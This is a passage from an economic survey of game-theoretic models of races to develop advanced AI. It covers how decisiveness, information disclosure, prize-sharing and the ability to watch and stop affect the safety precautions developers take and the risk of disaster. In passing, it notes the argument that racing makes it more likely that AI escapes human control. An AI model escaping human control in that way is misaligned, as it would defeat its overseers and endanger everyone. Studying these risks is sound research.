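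S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example with D = 20, the share is 44 per cent. It approaches one half as D grows, so a very large catastrophe requires nearly equal shares. Tan also considers a liability that only the deploying player bears, which restores the effect of the catastrophe on its decision. In a winner-take-all race between two players, the liability would have to be 2D to cover the harm to both. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum against global ruin, but argues that a smaller liability would still delay deployment.

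Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much comes from each laboratory counting only its own share of the harm it may cause. In the main calibration, three racing laboratories complete the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If the prize no longer depended on speed, they would take 55 months and the probability would fall to 12 per cent. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6 per cent.

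By this calculation, the contest accounts for 91 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule, but that share depends on the order of the steps. If each laboratory first had to count all the hazard from its own research, with the contest still in place, the probability would fall from 75 to 33 per cent, and the contest would account for only 39 per cent. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent when Gan assumes a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed.

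The two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that bears a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from a better chance at the prize. Weakening either cause therefore reduces the risk substantially, and even a partial measure helps. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's total value, which lowers e from 0.75 to 0.5, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. These figures illustrate the mechanism rather than measure its size. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories choose the pace of research assumed at the start. Discounting and shared hazard alone cannot explain that pace, so the contest has to account for the rest.

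States could share knowledge instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of pre-eminence are high, whether it prevents a race depends on how far apart the rivals are.

All these remedies need a prize that the winner can divide. Bova and colleagues assume the prize is divisible, and note that it could also be market share or economic power. Military dominance is much harder to divide than profits, and a state that had achieved it could ignore its promise to share. Prize-sharing is therefore hardest to arrange where e is likely to be highest.

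### Is the prize for advanced AI winner-take-all?

None of these models measures the winner's advantage. Tan assumes that the follower gets roughly nothing, Roussel and colleagues try W = 1 and W = 0.7, and Gan's main case implies e = 0.75.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for a very large prize before criticising it. On the view the paper calls "AGI Racing", whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. AI systems that can do most work would speed up economic and technological growth, and the resulting economic superiority would turn into military superiority. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, a commission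 that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. If it could not, defeat would be much less frightening, because the other countries could resist together and might catch up in time. The disagreement depends on how fast a lead in AI turns into military power and how fast the losers can copy the technology or defend against it. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI research accelerates sharply, but could otherwise be worth little. The commercial prize may be different because, as Gan notes, customers can switch to a later model, so the first firm might not stay ahead.

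They also argue that racing would be a mistake even if the prize were as large as its advocates believe, because a race makes it more likely that AI escapes human control. It also brings other dangers that the winner would share, such as gradually losing power to AI systems that each follow their instructions. They think cooperation would deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk. In the models, this argument is about how likely and how harmful a disaster would be, so it can hold even at W = 1. Since e is W/(1 + C), a state that would lose everything by defeat still has an e of only 0.1 if it thinks C is 9.

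Competitors act on the advantage they expect from winning, even if they are wrong about it. Suppose that two teams with public information and μ = 1 have a true e of 0.5 but both think it is 1. The disaster risk is then 67 per cent instead of 42, and each team's true expected payoff falls from 0.44 to 0.25. Such a belief can also be dangerous outside the safety race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, because a state convinced that its rival is about to gain lasting control over it may go to war to prevent that.

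## What if the stronger competitor does not always win?

In the safety race described so far, the competitor with the higher performance always wins, however small its lead. Real research is less predictable, because a weaker competitor may happen to try the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues (online 2023, in print 2024) therefore replace the all-or-nothing rule with the logistic rule. Their main model otherwise keeps the earlier assumptions. Two states draw their capabilities at random between 0 and μ, and only the winner's safety level affects the danger.

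Luck makes corner-cutting less rewarding in a close race. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 100 per cent under the all-or-nothing rule, but only to 73 per cent at a decisiveness of m = 10 and to 60 per cent at m = 4. Luck also means that the laggard, which is usually less careful, sometimes wins.

### Safety levels when luck matters

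If neither state knows any capability, each wins half the time, so cutting safety by a small ε costs it ε/2. The cut raises its chance of winning by

ε [F(μ) − F(0)] / μ,

where F(c) is the probability that a random capability plus luck is at most c. (Luck here is the difference between the two states' luck.) The term in brackets is therefore the probability that luck leaves the total between 0 and μ. Each extra win is worth es, and the gain equals the loss when

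s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]),

with a maximum of 1. Without luck the bracket equals 1, which gives the earlier result of μ/(2e). With μ = 1 and e = 1, the bracket is 0.86 at m = 10 and 0.73 at m = 5, so the safety level rises from 0.50 to 0.58 and then to 0.69.

For private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the rule

s(x) = ∫ F(c)^e dc / F(x)^e,

where the integral runs over all c up to the state's own capability x, and s again cannot exceed 1. Without luck, F(c) is c/μ and the rule becomes x/(1 + e), as in the earlier model.

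This rule is not exact when luck affects the race. The proof in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), adds luck to capability and lets a rival's safety level depend on the total, but a state cannot see its luck when it chooses how careful to be.

The error is visible when μ is close to zero. All capabilities are then the same, so there is nothing to learn and the three information cases must give the same answer. Under no information and public information, both states choose s = 2/(em). With e = 1 that is 2/m, but the private rule gives 2 ln 2/m, or about 1.39/m. The private rule therefore makes the states less careful than they would be and overstates the risk.

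Under public information, let P be the leader's chance of winning. If the leader cuts its safety by ε, its chance rises by mP(1 − P)ε. When e = 1, each extra win is worth s, and the cut costs the leader Pε in the races it would have won anyway. The same reasoning applies to the laggard, so their safety levels are

leader: 1 / (m(1 − P))

laggard: 1 / (mP),

as long as neither exceeds 1. But P itself depends on both safety levels as well as on the leader's lead in capability. No ordinary formula gives the safety levels directly from the lead, so Emery-Xu and colleagues find them by computer.

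Suppose m = 10 and e = 1. Two evenly matched states each choose a safety level of 0.2. If one state leads by 0.51, the leader chooses 0.5, the laggard chooses 0.125, and the leader wins 80 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, both safety levels approach their values in the race without luck. Armstrong and colleagues' model is therefore the special case where m is infinite, under all three information structures.

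### Risk and decisiveness

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. As m approaches zero, the race becomes a lottery and both states take full precautions.

The table shows the disaster risk for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the values they plot. The first column for private information uses their rule, and the second comes from solving numerically for each state's best choice, without the mistaken step.

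| Decisiveness m | No information | Private, published rule | Private, solved directly | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 37% | 47% |
| infinite | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

(The draft gives the risks at m = 4 and m = 7 for the published rule and for public information. It prints e = 0.2 beside them, but at that value and m = 4 no state would cut safety at all. The figures fit e = 0.9.)

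When information is public, risk does not always rise with decisiveness. At these values of μ and e, the risk is 52 per cent at m = 10 and 55 per cent at m = 20, then falls to 49.5 per cent as luck stops affecting the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues note this mild decline above m = 20. For public information, they prove only that the risk is higher at very large m than at very small m.

The decline occurs because luck makes close races safer and unequal races more dangerous. In the example with m = 10 and e = 1, two evenly matched states run an 80 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 100 per cent without luck. But when the lead is 0.51, luck raises the risk from 49 per cent to 57.5 per cent, partly because the weaker state, which is careless, now wins one race in five. When m is high, a little more luck adds more risk to unequal races than it removes from close ones.

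### Finding a rival close or far away

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects when states that know only their own capabilities also learn their rivals'. If the states find that they are far apart in capability, the leader can be more careful, but if they find that they are close, both cut safety to try to win.

Both effects are large at m = 7 in the race from the table. If two states both have a capability of 0.72 and know only their own strength, each chooses a safety level of about 0.50. If they know they are equally capable, each chooses 0.32, and the risk rises from 50 per cent to 68 per cent. For states with capabilities of 1.37 and 0.07, public information lowers the risk from 9 per cent to 2 per cent, mainly because the leader moves from a safety level of 0.92 to full precautions.

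Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning that a rival is far away outweighs the harm of learning that one is close, unless decisiveness (m) is high. In their plot for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. At m = 6, if one of two evenly matched states cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises to 65 per cent.

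They explain the switch by arguing that safety recovers faster under public information as m falls. With public information and a high m, the leader and the laggard perform almost equally well. A small gain in performance then raises a state's chance of winning at a rate of about m/4, so the reward for cutting safety shrinks in proportion to m. With private information, their performances are usually further apart, so a little luck hardly changes who wins and the states have less reason to become more careful.

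The direct solution does not support this. At these values of μ and e, private information is safer than public information at both m = 4 and m = 7, so the reported switch at m = 6 comes from the error in the private rule. As m falls from infinity to 7, the winner's average safety level rises from 0.51 to 0.63 under private information, but only to 0.53 under public information.

The published argument leaves out how luck affects weak states. Without luck, a state with a capability of 0.07 almost never wins, so its carelessness can hardly hurt it, and it chooses a safety level of 0.04. With luck at m = 7, it wins about one race in seven and chooses a safety level of about 0.24. Stronger states then face less reckless rivals and can be more careful too. Under public information, luck does not help the leader in an unequal race in a comparable way, because it makes the careful state less certain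 to win.

A lower winner's advantage can reverse the reported pattern. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, public information is safer in a race without luck, with a risk of 42 per cent compared with 56 per cent under private information. At m = 5, private information is safer, with a risk of about 7 per cent compared with 11 per cent under public information. These are only a few combinations of values, and luck may make public information comparatively safer at others. But they undermine the article's general advice that states should reveal their capabilities when decisiveness is low. In these examples, the choice also matters less when decisiveness is low, because both risks are much smaller than in a decisive race.

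The finding that no information is at least as safe as private information is better supported. Its proof relies on the faulty private rule, but the result also holds in every row of the table when the private case is solved directly. A state that does not know its own strength cannot tell whether it is a laggard with little to lose, and it knows that its rival cannot tell either. The draft compares no information with public information using plots at extreme values of μ and e instead of a full proof, and no information is at least as safe in all of them.

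### The condition for a race without luck

When m is infinite, the private rule is exact, so the earlier risk formulas apply for μ of at least 1 + e. Multiplying both formulas by 3μ² shows that public information is riskier when 3eμ − e² > (1 + e)². The threshold is therefore μ = ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e), which is 1.64 for e = 0.9. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly print (1 + e)³ in place of (1 + e)², which would give 2.84. Since the correct threshold is below 1 + e = 1.9, public information is riskier at every μ from 1.9 upwards.

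The plotted value of μ = 1.44 lies below 1.9, where the private risk follows a different formula, 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)). This gives a private risk of 0.4947, compared with a public risk of 0.4948. Because the two risks are almost equal without luck, a small error in the private rule is enough to change which kind of information appears safer at a finite m.

### When the loser's carelessness also matters

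So far, the loser's precautions have made no difference, because only the winner uses the technology. But a laboratory can have an accident while it is still developing or testing something, whether or not it later wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the probability of avoiding disaster depend on both states:

γ × (winner's safety level) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety level),

where γ is the winner's share, between one half and 1. The main model has γ = 1.

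With no information, the safety level is the earlier one multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e) = 1 − e(1 − γ),

before applying the maximum of 1. When a state wins, only a share γ of the overall safety comes from its own precautions. The remaining share of its precautions protects the outcome when its rival wins, which is worth only 1 − e to it. It therefore receives less of the benefit of being careful, but a cut in safety still improves its own chance of winning by as much as before.

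Economists call this a public-good problem, because each state bears the burden of its own precautions, which partly benefit the other. With μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 10, the risk under no information is 11 per cent if only the winner's precautions matter and 51 per cent if both states' precautions count equally. Both states choose the same safety level in this case, so their average equals the winner's level and the rise in risk comes entirely from weaker incentives.

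When states know their own capabilities, there is also a selection effect. The loser is more likely to be the weaker state, which usually takes fewer precautions, so giving the loser's choices more weight lowers overall safety even if no state changes its behaviour. The published calculations for private information use an extended form of the faulty rule, so their exact figures are unreliable. For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the race numerically at m = 5 and m = 10 and find that the risk rises steadily as γ falls from 1 to one half. They report that the pattern reverses below one half, but they think a state that never uses the technology is unlikely to contribute more danger than one that does.

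A low γ also makes a given winner's advantage more harmful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is high and both states contribute about equally to the danger, the risk under public information can become very high even when e is low. Lowering e helps in such a race because it reduces the reward for winning and makes each state care more about how its precautions protect a rival's success.

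The value of γ depends partly on how the technology develops. In the draft's example, several AI developers have fairly safe systems, and one developer suddenly discovers a much more powerful algorithm. The winner's precautions then matter most, so γ is close to 1. If progress is gradual, the losers may also have powerful systems by the end of the race, and γ is closer to one half. Emery and colleagues suggest that rules may have to cover all the competitors if the losers add much of the danger.

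The article also considers states that differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to fear disaster more than autocracies do, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. They find that races are safer when a disaster would harm the states more on average. But a state that fears disaster still becomes less careful when it races against a state that doesn't, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting.

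### Which races are decisive?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when a better-funded programme may spend its money on the wrong approach, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear.

AI research could fit either description. The draft argues that a lead in resources may be highly decisive if developers can reach the goal by training known algorithms with more data and computing power, but that luck matters more if they first need an unknown algorithm. Emery and colleagues therefore suggest, counterintuitively, that unpredictable progress may be safer than predictable progress because it gives competitors less reason to take risks. They add that unpredictable progress may also make safety research harder to plan, a difficulty their model leaves out because it assumes that everyone knows how to make the technology safer.

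In the race-or-pause model of Roussel and colleagues, luck also makes restraint easier. They compare σ = 0.1 with σ = 0.2, which correspond to m = 10 and m = 5. For two equal states in a winner-take-all race, where a safe win is worth 1, the higher σ lowers the loss from catastrophe needed for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8. The loss needed for a state to pause even while its rival races falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Racing still brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, but it improves a state's chance of winning by less.

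Nobody has measured decisiveness directly in such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify, and propose inferring states' beliefs about it from how quickly they expect progress and how certain they sound about key technical facts. This is an imperfect guide, because a state can be sure that a technology will arrive soon without being sure who will build it first. Two programmes might both be a year from success and confident of it, but if the order of arrival depends on which has fewer equipment failures, decisiveness is low.

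A better measure would compare competitors' early positions with the order in which they finished, across many similar races. For the safety race, researchers would also have to know how much time a given precaution adds, because the model's m describes how much a change in safety level alters the chance of winning. Races for entirely new and dangerous technologies are rare, and their participants often keep such details secret.

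Gan instead infers decisiveness from assumed behaviour, choosing the value at which racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to making AI more capable. In some variants that change the composition of the hazard, Gan refits decisiveness to keep this share at one half. The fitted value is therefore not independent evidence that a small lead has that much effect.

States act on how decisive they believe an advantage to be, so mistaken beliefs can themselves create danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress may lead states to cut safety for an advantage that is smaller than they think. A state that knows the claims are exaggerated may still respond if it expects its rival to believe them. With public information, e = 1 and two evenly matched states, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 if both believe that m is 4, but only 0.2 if both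 believe that it is 10. The risk rises from 50 per cent to 80 per cent, although neither state gains an advantage by lowering its safety level.

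## What if competitors can watch each other and stop?

In the safety race, each competitor chooses once, without seeing its rival's choice, but laboratories in a real race work for years, watch one another and can stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also said he would prefer that, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why it is so hard for competitors to stop together.

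In their model, two firms start level and advance at the same constant speed until they stop for good, so a firm's technology equals the time it has spent in the race. Its profit at each moment rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The shared hazard depends only on the frontier, the more advanced of the two technologies. If both firms stop in time, the hazard ends and they keep earning from what they have built. Because both advance at the same known speed, a firm can be uncertain only about whether or when its rival has stopped.

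### The ceiling and the floor

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Once a firm's rival has stopped, a little more progress raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but exposes them to the hazard. The firm therefore continues as long as the percentage gain per unit of time exceeds the hazard.

The ceiling is the first date at which a firm level with its rival would stop if the rival's technology stayed where it was. In symbols, it is the first t at which

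∂ log π(t, t) / ∂(own technology) ≤ λ(t),

where π is profit and λ is the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove by backward induction that no equilibrium goes beyond this date:

1. If only one firm is still active at the ceiling, it stops, because the hazard now outweighs the gain.
2. If both are active, each knows that its own stop would make the other stop at once, for the reason just given. Stopping therefore secures safe profits against a level rival.
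3. A firm that continues can do no better than it would against a rival frozen at the ceiling, and even that is worse than stopping. Both firms therefore stop.

Past the ceiling, a firm that expected its rival to keep racing might well do the same, since the hazard would continue anyway. Tan assumes this situation when the cost of a catastrophe drops out of each player's decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping helps prevent a catastrophe because the rival sees it and stops too. The argument also works with more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows the others will follow in turn.

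There is also a floor, the date at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. By assumption, a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own, so the last active firm always wants to go at least that far. The firms cannot plan to stop together before the ceiling, because each would gain by continuing a moment longer and pulling ahead once the other had stopped. In every equilibrium, they therefore stop either together at the ceiling or at different dates before it.

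The two limits can be close. In an example where two firms sell the same good and better technology lowers their costs, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59.

### How the division of profits moves the ceiling

In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which they call a score contest, the firms divide profits by the logistic formula that earlier gave the chance of winning:

profit of i = A exp(βx_i) × exp(γx_i) / (exp(γx_i) + exp(γx_j)).

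Here x_i and x_j are the two technologies, A sets the scale, β is the rate at which a better technology enlarges the market, and γ is the steepness of the contest. At γ = 0 each firm gets half regardless of which one leads. A firm that leads by one unit gets 73 per cent at γ = 1 and 88 per cent at γ = 2. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at rate κ as the frontier advances.

For a firm level with its rival, further progress raises profit at the rate β through the larger market and γ/2 through a larger share. The ceiling is where the hazard equals β + γ/2, so

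ceiling = (1/κ) log((β + γ/2) / λ₀).

The table uses β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2. Its last column gives the probability of a disaster before the firms reach the ceiling.

| Steepness γ | Floor | Ceiling | Disaster risk up to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

Two firms that maximised their joint profit would stop at 1.0 for every value of γ, because any market share that one gains, the other loses. Only competition takes them further. Suppose γ = 1 and both firms have reached 2, where the hazard is 0.45. If both continue, each gains only 0.3 from the growing market, so both lose. But if one stops, the other still gains 0.8 by continuing alone, and the firm that stopped loses market share while still facing the danger. Perfect visibility therefore limits the race, but the firms still go further than is best for them jointly.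 With three firms and the same formula, the ceiling at γ = 1 would rise from 3.5 to 3.9.

When the contest is very steep, the firms may stop before the ceiling, and at different times. The first to stop becomes the laggard, and the other continues for a while to enlarge its share. If the first firm had gone a little further, the other would have too. At γ = 1, close to the ceiling, each extra 0.1 of progress by the first firm leads the other to stop about 0.04 later. The first firm's future profits rise by about 8 per cent from its own progress and fall by about 6 per cent from the other's longer run, so the first firm gains by continuing to the ceiling.

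At γ = 2, the survivor responds more strongly and stops about 0.07 later. The first firm gains about 13 per cent and loses about 15 per cent. A laggard that expects its rival to match most of its progress has little reason to continue. With a discount rate of 0.1, the formulas give an equilibrium in which one firm stops at about 3.9, with 38 per cent of the market, and the other at about 4.2. Discouragement therefore lowers the disaster risk only slightly, from 94 per cent at the ceiling to 88 per cent.

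### When news of a stop arrives late

Backward induction relies on a firm seeing immediately that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that the news arrives after a random delay averaging 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped makes no progress while its rival pulls ahead, and the hazard continues.

To isolate the effect of the delay, they use an example in which the ceiling is zero, so with instant news both firms would stop at the start. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own technology and shrinks at rate β with its rival's (β has a new meaning here), and the hazard λ is constant and larger than α. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and a discount rate r of 0.1, the values of three courses of action, as multiples of current profit, are:

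- both stop now: 1/r = 10
- both race until disaster: 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18
- one stops and the other never does: 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74 for the one that stops.

A firm that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival finds out. If the rival will race until it hears the news, stopping first is better than racing forever only when

ω > rα / (λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 in the example. Below that rate, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, although stopping at once also remains one. Above it, every equilibrium in this example ends the race in finite time.

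At a detection rate of 1/15, news takes 15 units of time on average to reach a rival, while a disaster takes only one unit on average if the race continues. A firm at the threshold therefore has about a 6 per cent chance that its rival hears in time. It is still willing to stop because racing is worth so little compared with a safe ending. By the same formula, firms need faster news if progress is more profitable or if they are less patient, but slower news is enough if the technology is more dangerous.

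Even when news travels fast enough, each firm would rather stop second and keep the lead it gains before it hears that its rival has stopped. The race then becomes a war of attrition, in which both firms lose value by continuing and each hopes the other will stop first. In the example with ω = 10, if one firm stops and the other continues until it hears, the firm that stopped expects 8.9 and the other expects 9.5, so a firm can gain 0.6 by outlasting its rival. But while both race, each loses value at a rate of 7.5 per unit of time, so racing for less than a tenth of a unit of time longer uses up that gain. At ω = 20, the gain is about half as large. Fudenberg and Koh show that the average overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

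Their guarantee for general profit functions is much weaker than the result for this example. Applied to the same numbers, it takes effect only when ω exceeds about 18, and at ω = 50 it still allows an average overshoot of up to 0.45. All these calculations take the speed of news as given. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that decides whether to speak.

### Doubts about the rival

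The argument for stopping also assumes that the rival is rational and will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a second type of firm that never stops, whatever it sees. They measure trust by the prior odds, the probability that the rival is rational divided by the probability that it is not.

Rational firms can both stop at an agreed date, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow. An agreed date can fail if a firm keeps racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. The table shows what a rational firm expects from each option when the prior odds that its rival is rational are 0.09, an 8 per cent chance. The other numbers are as before.

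| Detection rate ω | Stop at the agreed date | Race until there is proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At a detection rate of ω = 0.3, proof takes so long to arrive that a firm does better to stop at the agreed date. At ω = 0.5, waiting for proof is better, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so nobody stops and disaster is certain. At ω = 2, a rational rival reacts quickly enough that stopping first is worthwhile. More transparency therefore ends cooperation when ω reaches about 0.43 and makes it possible again when ω reaches about 1.79.

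For a given detection rate, there are usually three zones of trust. With low trust, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. With medium trust, rational firms stop at once in one equilibrium and never stop in another. With high trust, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most (ℓ*/ℓ)², where ℓ is the prior odds and ℓ* is the level at which stopping first becomes worthwhile. When detection is fast, the medium zone disappears.

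Restored cooperation is not very secure near the boundary. With prior odds of 0.09 and ω = 2, the formula guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 90 per cent. Instant detection lowers that limit to 30 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh note that the probability can then fall to zero, but only if one firm leads by stopping and the other follows, so the firms would need to know which of them leads.

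A firm in this example will stop even when there is a 92 per cent chance that its rival never will, again because of the gap between 10 and 1.18. With instant detection, it is willing to stop first if it thinks there is at least a 5 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, racing would be less bad and the required chance would rise to 13 per cent. These thresholds therefore depend heavily on how bad the race is, while the two opposite effects of transparency come from the incentives themselves.

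### If the danger remains or a firm can start again

In the model so far, the danger ends when both firms stop. Suppose instead that a powerful technology remains dangerous for as long as it exists. A firm then bears the existing hazard whether it stops or not, and only the increase counts against further progress. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm level with its rival stops when its percentage gain falls below

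λ′(t) / (r + λ(t)),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows. A severe but constant hazard does not stop the race at all. Raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere even prolongs it, because the firms have less of a future to protect. In the score contest above, this ratio can never exceed κ, which is 0.4. The gain at γ = 1 is 0.8, so the ceiling of 3.5 disappears and the firms never want to stop.

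In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can also resume after stopping. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the firms' top speed of one. The hazard is positive only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can "pace", meaning that they advance together at speed g.

If the hazard takes a constant value λ whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how λ compares with two cut-offs. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because a firm earns more from a race even if its rival responds. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is not an equilibrium. Between the cut-offs, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

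In the middle range, the firms stay in step because they fear a race. If one runs ahead, the other starts to race as soon as it notices. A delay in noticing matters here because firms see only the models their rivals have deployed, not the more advanced ones still in the laboratory. During a lag of length L, a firm can build up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.20 when the hazard is 0.7, and up to 0.61 when it is 0.9. If the hazard is 1 or more, pacing survives any lag, and if it is below 0.5, pacing fails even with no lag.

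Slowing down alone may achieve little when the rival does not respond. In one example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.345 per unit of current profit if it races too, and 0.340 if it first waits for the rival to catch up. Gan finds something similar among laboratories that each set a constant pace. When one adopts the pace that would be best for all, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. By contrast, a visible stop at Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling ends the whole race, because the rival then has no reason to continue.

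Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms can resume racing after they stop, the backward induction behind the ceiling fails. The threat of renewed racing could then push firms past the ceiling, but it could also lead them to stop well below it.

### Secret progress

In another group of models, players cannot see how far a rival has got. These are preemption games, in which each player decides when to make a final move, such as filing for a patent, and does better by moving first. Waiting improves the invention but risks losing the race.

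In the model of Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011), secrecy makes the race last longer. Two firms improve their inventions at random times and keep the improvements secret until one firm files for a patent. Each firm files once the value of its invention passes a threshold, which falls over time. When a long time passes without a filing, a firm reasons that its rival has probably made progress too and is close to filing, so it settles for a less valuable invention.

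In a simplified example, improvements arrive once per unit of time on average, their sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the winner takes everything. Research costs nothing, but the firms discount the future at a rate of 0.5. An inventor without rivals would wait for a value of 2. With a rival whose progress is secret, Hopenhayn and Squintani's equations give a threshold of about 1.29 at the start, which falls towards 0.67.

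If both firms can see each other's progress, they stop waiting by the time the average value of their two inventions reaches 0.67. The race is then about as hurried from the start as a secret race becomes after a very long time. A firm that sees its rival is about to file will file just before it. The rival expects this and files earlier still, and so on down to small inventions. Secrecy prevents this because neither firm knows when the other is close to filing.

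Secrecy can even benefit the firms. If the loser's payoff does not depend on the winner's invention, firms file too early to maximise their joint profit even under secrecy, but secrecy delays filing and so brings them closer to the date that would. Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that stronger patents do not always speed up filing, because they raise the value of a later, better invention as well as that of the present one.

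A firm may also not know whether it has a rival. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, model two competitors that enter at random times and reveal themselves only when they move. They find that firms tend to waste less value by moving too early when this information is private.

Secret bad news also leads to delay, but for a different reason. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025), two firms receive separate signals about whether the same project is good. A firm that invests first has to consider that its rival may have held back because it privately learned that the project is bad.

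Suppose that half of all projects are good and that a bad one gives each firm bad news half the time. A firm that has had no bad news puts the chance of a good project at 67 per cent if it knows nothing about its rival's news, and at 80 per cent if it can see that the rival has had none either. Firms with private signals therefore gather more evidence before they invest. However, *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* shows that disclosure makes no difference to welfare when firms are alike and compete for a winner-take-all prize, because competition eliminates the whole gain with or without disclosure.

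Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, argues that secrecy has the opposite effect when it also hides the final move. In one example, a company studies whether self-driving cars are feasible but cannot see whether a competitor has begun mass production. If it could, it could keep studying, knowing that it could still be first. Instead, the chance that a competitor has already started grows with every month of study. Bai concludes that players have a stronger motive to preempt and tend to learn less before they act. In some equilibria, they study up to a certain point and then act at a random time, which a lone decision-maker would have no reason to do.

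The kind of information hidden from a firm therefore matters more than the amount. Firms tend to wait when a rival's progress or bad news is hidden but its final move is visible, and to hurry when the move itself is hidden.

Whether a longer race is safer depends on what the firms do during it. In a preemption game, a firm that waits improves or tests its technology before release, so secrecy about progress may make a dangerous technology safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the research itself is dangerous, so the risk is higher when firms cannot see each other stop and therefore race for longer. In principle, an arrangement could avoid both problems by letting laboratories confirm that a rival had stopped without revealing how far it had got, though inspectors might find it hard to check that a laboratory had stopped without learning about its progress.

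Firms that watch each other's releases also learn from them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm can also let its rival take the risk of a first trial and learn from the result. If both wait, deployment may come later than would be best for the two firms together.

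## Would a competitor choose to reveal what it knows?

Laboratories publish test results, give demonstrations and apply for patents, so they decide much of what their rivals learn. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races with public and private information but don't let competitors choose what to reveal. A competitor with that choice has to consider how its rival would respond. News of progress may make the rival give up, but it may also show that the goal is within reach, or that the rival needs to hurry.

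### Announcing a lead

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. At every moment, each firm chooses how hard to work. More effort brings breakthroughs sooner, but its cost rises with the square of the effort. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough, but not that it hasn't. The proof does not give away the technology, much as a rocket launch shows what a rocket can do but not how to build one.

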